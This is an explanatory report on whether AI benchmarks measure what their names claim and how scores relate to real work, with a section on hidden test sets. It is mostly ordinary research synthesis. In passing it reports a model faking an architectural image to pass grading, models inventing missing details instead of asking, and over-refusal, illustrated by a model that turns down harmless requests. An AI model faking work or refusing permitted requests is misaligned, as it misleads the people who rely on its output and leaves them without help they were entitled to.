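Scores on safety tests with the same label were often weakly correlated. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, some correlations were close to zero or negative. The tests may still be good, because a safety concept can have several independent parts. Doctors score the health of newborn babies on five signs that need not go together, and the total is still useful. But a good result on one "bias" benchmark shows little about how a model would do on another.

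The method can detect real differences between concepts. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it turns down harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts.

Sharing a scoring format often predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing the concept they were named for. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, format was about twice as strong a predictor as concept (0.275 against 0.138). When formats were grouped only by whether a language model grades the test, sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

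BBQ is intended to test social bias, but its accuracy scores seem to reflect reasoning ability more than bias. In one item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. The difference between the correlations was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial launches, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reading questions.

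### Are economic benchmarks a separate kind?

Leaderboards increasingly include tests of paid work alongside academic questions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) examined whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything separate. It used data from the ranking company Artificial Analysis on 421 model configurations (a model at a given effort setting) and twelve benchmarks. The four economic benchmarks were GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two from the Tau-Bench family, which simulates customer service. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

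The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. With one factor and standardised scores,

score on a benchmark = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark,

and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.9 give a correlation of 0.81.

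A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it explains, with each benchmark contributing one unit to the total. A common rule keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total for twelve benchmarks. The second was 0.91, below the 1.57 required. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the rule still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

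In the predictive test, each economic benchmark's scores were predicted from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, so this test supported an explanation based on several abilities over one based on a single ability.

The results disagree because the tests measure different things. The structural test checks whether a second factor is large enough to distinguish from noise, which is hard to show with 96 configurations. The predictive test checks whether any extra detail improves a forecast, and a pattern too small to count as a factor can still do that. For example, a three-factor summary can record that a model is slightly better at agentic work than its average suggests.

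Neither result shows that the economic benchmarks are special. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods fitted the data less well. The eleven predictors included the other three economic tests, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test.

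### One general ability, or several shared causes

Other studies find a dominant factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and treats this as strong evidence of a general capability. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the dominant factor explained almost 70% of the variation, though up to three factors passed the usual check.

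Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because models have a real general ability that they use on every test, as many psychologists believe people do. Or models may have separate abilities that improve together because they have the same causes. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, and developers train on much of the same text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

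Release date alone can produce a substantial correlation. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same age, but both improve steadily, so that date explains half of the variation in each. Their correlation across all models will be √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, so date could account for much of it but probably not all.

Three studies each adjusted for one of these causes and measured what was left. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 reasoning tasks and adjusted for model size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adjusted for release date, as Zhu did, but had complete data for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

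| Study | Measure | Removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Average correlation | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Average correlation | Release date | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Share of largest factor | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Share of largest factor | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The connections weakened but remained substantial. Zhu's drop is also uncertain, with an interval that includes zero. These adjustments can't settle the question in either direction. The remaining connections may come from other shared causes, such as training data, and the adjustments may have removed some of the effect of real general ability, since developers build larger models to get it.

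The size of the largest factor also depends on the method. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, three factors of 41%, 37% and 14% replaced the dominant one of 72%, even without model size in the analysis. A similar transformation raised the share of Zhu's largest factor to 92%.

Some evidence points to separate abilities. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The structure they preferred had one general factor, which rose strongly with model size, and a smaller factor for each benchmark. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, had no clear relation to size but rose sharply with instruction training. Instruction-trained models also had lower values on the factor specific to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. If one ability explained all the scores,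 training should not raise one factor and lower another. However, the study is observational, and the instruction-trained models may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common creativity factor across 83 models. This factor hardly shrank after adjustment for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But fluid reasoning is only one part of general ability, so creativity scores could still reflect the other parts.

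Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the largest factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the factor would produce almost exactly this average through arithmetic alone. Because the five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores, which leaves remainders that sum to about zero. Five such remainders have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. He also reports that the largest factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, but the later group has only four models.

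### Data that would separate the two readings

The most informative evidence would come from training several models of the same size on the same amount of text, but giving one of them much more mathematics. If that model also scored higher in law and medicine, this would be evidence of a general ability. If it improved only in mathematics, the correlations between benchmark scores across published models would more likely come from developers improving many skills at once. Such experiments are expensive at the scale of leading models, and results from small models may not apply to larger ones.

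Some data that are easier to collect would also help. Comparing many models released within the same few months would hold release date roughly constant. Testing skills that no developer had trained for would show whether high scores extend beyond common targets, and putting the same questions in several formats would separate ability from the effects of formatting. Giving models equal practice before testing would remove differences in preparation. Wang and Heckel found that this brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test closer together, but evidence of a general ability would have to come from less similar subjects.

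Researchers also need to state their predictions in advance. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that saying a benchmark measures "reasoning" requires a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities. Such a theory might predict that better reasoning improves planning but not factual recall. Without such a prediction, almost any set of correlations can seem to support the name.

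### What a composite index can tell a buyer

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. If the benchmarks correlate strongly, the index is a very consistent measure of whatever they share. For k benchmarks with an average correlation of r, the usual formula for consistency is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With Zhu's twelve benchmarks and r = 0.79, the formula gives 9.48 / 9.69 = 0.98. Doubling the number of similar benchmarks would raise it only to 0.99. The result would be the same whether the benchmark scores reflected a shared general ability or merely rose with release date, so a high value doesn't show what the index measures.

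The difference between the two readings hardly matters for rough comparisons. A simple average predicted most of the variation in economic scores, so a model far ahead on an index will probably be better at most of the tasks the index covers. Small differences at the top are much less reliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group.

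The choice of benchmarks also determines what an index favours. With equal weights, eight academic tests count twice as much as four economic ones. Two models with the same total can have very different strengths, so a firm that wants a customer-service agent should look at the customer-service scores. Zhu therefore recommends publishing the separate scores, and also recommends comparing models released at about the same time.

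An average is most misleading when models that score high on one part tend to score low on another. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 45% of harmless ones, and another refuses 45% and answers 95%. Both would score 70% on a "safety" index that averaged the two results, although the first is too cautious to be useful and the second helps with most harmful requests.

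## Benchmark scores compared with real work

Even if one model scored highest on every benchmark, a firm with twenty-year-old code would still need to know whether that model would get more of its work done. That evidence has to come from outside the benchmarks. Researchers have sought it by running randomised trials, asking maintainers to judge repairs that passed the tests, following developers at work and building tests from paid jobs.

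### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But in a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points on average, according to ClawdBytes (2026).

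The slowdown is consistent with the scores. SWE-bench measures whether a model can resolve an issue alone, while the trial measured how using a model affected the time taken by people who already knew the code. A developer who knows where a fault is may gain little from a model's search for it, and still has to read the model's output.

The 19% figure is for tools that are now well out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

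| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

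A trial underestimates AI's average benefit when developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose that AI saves half the time on 30 of a developer's 100 tasks and 5% on the other 70, and that all of them would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer withholds 15 of the 30 tasks that benefit most, the trial will measure only 12.9%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. METR (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but the trial can't show by how much.

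METR has since tried other methods. From records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster, and called this a soft upper limit on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, because time savings can overstate the value gained. For example, a researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour may have saved days on something that wasn't worth building by hand. Self-reports can also be inflated. ClawdBytes reports that METR looked into seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and that the two whose work was public seemed to have overstated it substantially.

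### Would a maintainer accept the repair?

SWE-bench accepts any repair that passes its tests, but in real projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 repairs by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divides the models' acceptance rates by this 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

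Each model attempted the same 95 issues, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the automatic tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged roughly 32%, about 24 points lower. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on the 68% acceptance rate for just 47 human repairs, which has a margin of about ±13 points. The model in METR's example would score 62% if the true human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty, but the gap was larger without the adjustment, at 35 points.

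Unfair tests, such as those OpenAI found in its audits, could have failed some good repairs. Maintainers checked 31 failed repairs covering 27 issues and found a valid repair for only one issue. The confidence interval for one in 27 reaches about 18%. If maintainers had accepted 18% of all the failed repairs, about 8 of the 35 points would be recovered.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the fault or broke other code, and others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 issues and GPT-5 on 61, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Code quality could matter more than the two-issue gap to a firm that has to maintain the code for years.

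A human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise, while these models had one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so the results don't show a limit on what the models can do. They are also more than a year old. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

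### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers over 28 months. Output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

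The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not gaming the public target in the easiest way, by splitting their work into smaller changes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in merged changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though the number of reversals per developer rose as developers merged more changes overall.

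To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% on adoption, and the total gain reached about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time in early 2026. If the main estimate is right, AI therefore multiplied the company's output by between 1.46 and 2.09.

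The company adopted three new Claude models during the study, and the last two had looked like large advances on benchmarks. Developers who used AI did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of the three releases. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and a better model could have helped both groups through the company's automated reviewers.

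The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older projects dated back only to 2012, so the firm with twenty-year-old code shouldn't expect a doubling. He and colleagues describe the company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, as close to an ideal case.

### From lines of code to finished software

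A pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from before they adopted AI tools, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | After adoption, relative to before |
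|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily more code can substitute for this human work, and get an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where 0 would mean that it can't substitute at all. For a single stage that depends equally on code and human work, both set to 1 at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

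output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and the human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a much better coding model might hardly change what a team delivers until someone speeds up the rest of the process.

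The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where a tool with five users can be worth the effort. The comparison isn't a randomised trial, so people may adopt AI just as they start a busy project. The researchers ran the same analysis on non-AI coding tools to test for this problem.

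### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmarks try to get closer to real work by using jobs that people have been paid to do. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. They excluded categories that need physical work, a long wait for results or anything else their grading website couldn't handle, leaving 43. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 Upwork categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

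An AI agent gets a client's brief and files, and people compare its work with what a professional produced for the same brief. The agent's work passes if a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work and it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The graders agreed more than 94% of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly everything fails.

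The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, or 6 of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%, so the rise is well beyond chance. Part of the rise may be due to the harness, which gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed.

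The Center also tried to replace its human graders with an AI agent calibrated on older models. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human graders passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a view of a bathroom, and a grader had to open the crude 3D model underneath to detect this. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90.

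OpenAI's GDPval covers shorter tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Expert graders compare the results with a professional's work. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agrees with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agree with one another. Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near human level on GDPval in 2025, when the same generation was failing almost every freelance project. Artificial Analysis publishes its own version, GDPval-AA, which gives ratings instead of percentages. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA in the summer of 2026. That rating shows how the model compares with its rivals, not what share of its work a client would accept.

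In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which is a large part of the job for many freelancers.

### Average success and consistency

A buyer who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs it to succeed dependably. Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). Their twelve reliability measures cover whether repeated attempts agree, whether performance survives changes in wording or conditions, whether the model can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures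 do. Accuracy rose steadily between the models of early 2024 and those of late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

Average success can rise faster than consistency because a model often learns to do a task sometimes before it can do it every time. If it passes a task with probability p, the chance that two attempts agree is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Suppose an old model always passes 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. Its average is 60%, and its attempts always agree. A new model still passes the 60 and now passes the others half the time. Its average rises to 80%, but its agreement falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If a later version passes those 40 tasks 90% of the time, the average reaches 96% and agreement recovers to only 93%.

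The new model matches or beats the old one on every task, so a programmer who checks each result should prefer it. Someone who can't check might reasonably prefer the old model because its failures are predictable. The Princeton researchers also found that agents often coped with a server that stopped responding but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the models are at least a year old. Errors in the benchmark can also make a model look less reliable than it is, because a correct and confident answer counts as overconfidence if the answer key is wrong. When the team removed known errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

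### Why a pass can be worth less at work

These studies point to several different causes, and a better model would remove only some of them.

Some requests at work are unclear. OpenAI notes that open-source issues were written for people who would discuss them, often at length. Benchmark builders remove vague tasks because nobody can grade them fairly, but removing them makes the benchmark easier than the job in one respect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that in a 2024 test with incomplete requests, models tended to invent the missing details instead of asking for them. Newer models may ask more often, but a benchmark with only complete requests wouldn't show whether they do.

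Even a clear request may leave out context the model needs, such as that a customer depends on an old feature or that the team abandoned a similar design last year. Missing context may help explain why developers in He and colleagues' study gained less on older code, though the older projects also used older technology. Giving the model better documentation might help more than switching to a model with a higher benchmark score.

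Checking the work also takes time. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The steady rate of reversals is therefore only modest evidence that quality held up, since people don't reverse a faulty change if nobody has noticed the fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less clear pattern in the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

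Failed attempts can also use up the savings. An attempt by Fable 5 at a freelance project had a budget of up to $150. If a client spends all of it, succeeds 15.8% of the time and otherwise hires a freelancer, trying the AI first saves money only when

0.158 × freelancer's price > $150,

which means projects that cost more than about $950. That is well above the $200 median, even before the client spends any time judging the result.

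Even if the model makes no mistakes, bottlenecks elsewhere can remain. If a team releases software once a month because customers need time to test it, finishing the code sooner won't make releases more frequent.

Finally, a benchmark counts every failure equally, but some failures cost an employer far more than others. Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks and each failure costs $10 to fix. Another fails only 5%, but one in ten of its failures costs $1,000, perhaps because it charges the wrong customer, and the rest cost $10 each. Over 100 tasks, the first agent's failures cost $100 on average. The second agent's cost 4.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $545, although it has the higher score.

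### Scores and usefulness have risen together

Rising benchmark scores still reflect some real progress. As models improved on benchmarks, METR's estimates moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. These gains also tracked the timing of major model launches. Software releases grew too, though much less than commits. A model from 2026 is more useful for programming than one from 2023, as the benchmark scores indicated.

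This agreement over time is weaker evidence for any particular benchmark than it seems. If newer models are more useful, almost any test on which they also score higher will correlate with usefulness. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor that Zhu found in models' scores.

A strong correlation across generations can also become very weak among the current leaders, which statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose that scores across several years of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each point of score adds one point of usefulness. Everything else that affects usefulness, such as code quality or how well a model asks questions, adds variation with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The correlation between score and usefulness is then

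20 / √(20² + 9.7²) = 0.90.

Among the leading models, scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If the other influences vary as much as before, the correlation is

2 / √(2² + 9.7²) = 0.20.

Each point of score still corresponds to the same improvement in real work, but other differences between the models now matter more than their differences in score. If the measured scores also have independent errors of 1.8 points, the correlation drops to 0.15. A benchmark may therefore still measure something useful despite a weak correlation among the best models. But a strong correlation across generations isn't enough to show that its scores can be used to identify the best model today.

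Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were nearly tied on Artificial Analysis's general index, with scores of 61 and 60. But Opus led by more than 100 points on GDPval-AA, enough to win about 64% of direct comparisons.

The most direct way to find out which leading model is more useful would be to assign models to comparable work at random. If maintainers accepted 60% of one model's changes and 65% of another's, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,470 changes per model. METR's four maintainers reviewed far fewer, but 66 developers at the company studied by He and colleagues produce enough changes for both models in a month. The company would need somewhat more because changes by the same developer aren't independent.

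## Hidden and regularly renewed test sets

A company that tests two models on its own unpublished code knows that neither developer has tuned its model to the test. Benchmark makers can get some of that protection by keeping their items secret or replacing them often.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) showed what can happen when test sets are public by deliberately training BART, a small language model from 2019, on test material from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of benchmarks. BART then scored up to 99.5% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, while GPT-4o, the best model on HELM's leaderboard, scored 80.4%. New questions about other stories would have immediately shown that BART's score was inflated.

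### How scores leak the answers

A hidden test set can safely be reused only a limited number of times, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Kaggle, a site that has run machine learning competitions since 2010, gives contestants the test items without the answers. Contestants upload predictions, and the site publishes a score.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can exploit these scores. With 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the method is:

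1. Answer all the questions by tossing coins, submit the list, and repeat this hundreds of times.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. Answer each question with the majority verdict of the lists that remain.

Each list that remains was merely lucky, but being lucky means that it agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, typically on 50.6% of the questions. A majority vote adds up these tiny advantages. For k submissions and n questions, its expected score is roughly

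0.5 + 0.225 × √(k/n).

With 700 submissions and 4,000 questions, this comes to 59%. On questions that didn't count towards the published scores, the answers are still right only half the time. Rounding the scores hardly helps. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points here.

An honest developer does something similar, though much less efficiently, by trying many changes to a model and keeping those that raise its hidden-set score. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, estimated that they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 (cited in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, 2026).

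### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the site repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, and published scores rounded to the nearest 2 points, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 70% |
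| 3 | 68.9% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 72% |

The contestant can't tell that the second submission did better than the third, so they can't exploit small fluctuations. The published score can rise at most 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are. Guessing by coin toss also soon stops working, because each new best score makes the next one less likely.

The advantage grows with the number of submissions. Leaving out constant factors, the largest error in the published scores can grow as

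ordinary leaderboard: √(k/n)

Ladder: (log k / n)^(1/3)

best that any rule could guarantee: (log k / n)^(1/2).

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but the second by only 1.26. However, the Ladder needs many items. Halving its error takes eight times as many, while halving ordinary sampling error takes four times as many. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the rule, which reduces the factor of eight to about 5.7.

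Organisers may not know what margin to use, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. For two systems that disagree on 10% of 500 issues, that is about 1.4 points. New records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous record by a median of only 0.8 points, so with a margin of that size, the site would have held back at least half of them until the combined gain exceeded the margin.

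Blum and Hardt tested this version against the coin-tossing attack on 4,000 simulated answers. Kaggle's usual method gave increasingly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. The contestants had overfitted very little, so this second result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that the competition needed it.

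The rule also has weaknesses. A contestant with several accounts can get separate feedback through each one, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when the test set is small.

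### Why Kaggle's scores held up

In practice, repeated feedback has caused less overfitting on Kaggle than the theory allows. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the winners are decided by scores on the private part, which are revealed only at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with 90 public test items and another whose 4,000 or so items were brain recordings from only seven people.

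*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, saying that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples include the competitions with the largest gaps, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) agrees with Roelofs and colleagues and calls their results deeply surprising.

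Blum and Hardt's explanation is that someone who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last is, in effect, following the Ladder rule voluntarily. Kaggle's contestants have a reason to do this, because they can lose the prize if they overfit the public part. An AI company that puts its public score in a launch announcement has much less reason to do so. Many hidden AI benchmarks also have only a hundred or so items, which makes them more like Kaggle's exceptions than its typical competitions.

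Scoring only once on the private part of a test set also removes the advantage of publishing whichever of many versions was luckiest on the public part, because that luck doesn't carry over to new items.

### Three current arrangements

Kaggle's contestants upload answers, but a commercial language model usually stays on its developer's servers. To test the model, the benchmark's owner has to send it the questions.

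Scale AI, which produces training data, also runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that Scale keeps the test items unpublished, has experts write and review them, and may exclude a model whose developer could already have seen the prompts. They also point out that Scale's two businesses conflict, because its customers gain an advantage without cheating if the training data it sells resembles the tests it writes. Meta, whose models compete on such rankings, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

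The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, divides ARC-AGI's hidden tasks into two sets. The private set, which very few people can access, is for its prize competition, and the "semi-private" set is for testing commercial models. According to the foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, developers must agree not to retain the tasks, and the foundation releases a new version about once a year because it expects some leakage anyway. AI companies are among its donors, but it publishes their names and gives them no access to the hidden tasks.

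The foundation also compares each system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a system will often do better on them. If the gap between the two scores shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The gap can also shrink without a leak, because two scores near 100% can't be far apart.

Small test sets make these gaps hard to interpret. The foundation accepts an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 result if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 points. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set has 120 tasks, and the public evaluation set is the same size. If both were random samples, a system with a true accuracy of 75% on each would show a gap of more than 3 points about 59% of the time. The foundation matched the two sets for difficulty, which should reduce the variation but can't eliminate it. *Modality-Driven Search with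 Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, and interprets this as a sign of limited overfitting. If we treat the tasks as random samples, the gap is 3.2 ± 11 points, which is also compatible with a lot of overfitting.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that only 13 of 66 papers reported results on both public and private tasks. Scores were typically 10% to 20% lower on the private tasks, though part of that drop is probably due to difficulty, since the foundation says the public tasks in the first version are easier.

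In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a government-run alternative that tests models on data kept in a closed environment. Organisations with suitable data contribute a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. If NIST runs a model on its own machines, the developer never receives the test items, which protects them better than a promise to delete them. NIST has long kept the data secret in its face recognition tests.

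The programme is still very small. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period began in August 2026 with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch, NIST had results for one model. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and plans to publish uncertainty measures with the scores. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others. Participation is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to hand over their most valuable models, although NIST promises to protect them as controlled government information.

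| Arrangement | What developers receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Test items without answers, and repeated public scores | Contestants can overfit the public ranking |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Prompts during the test, then scores | The company that writes the tests also sells training data |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | Tasks during the test, then scores | Outsiders can't check that developers delete the tasks |
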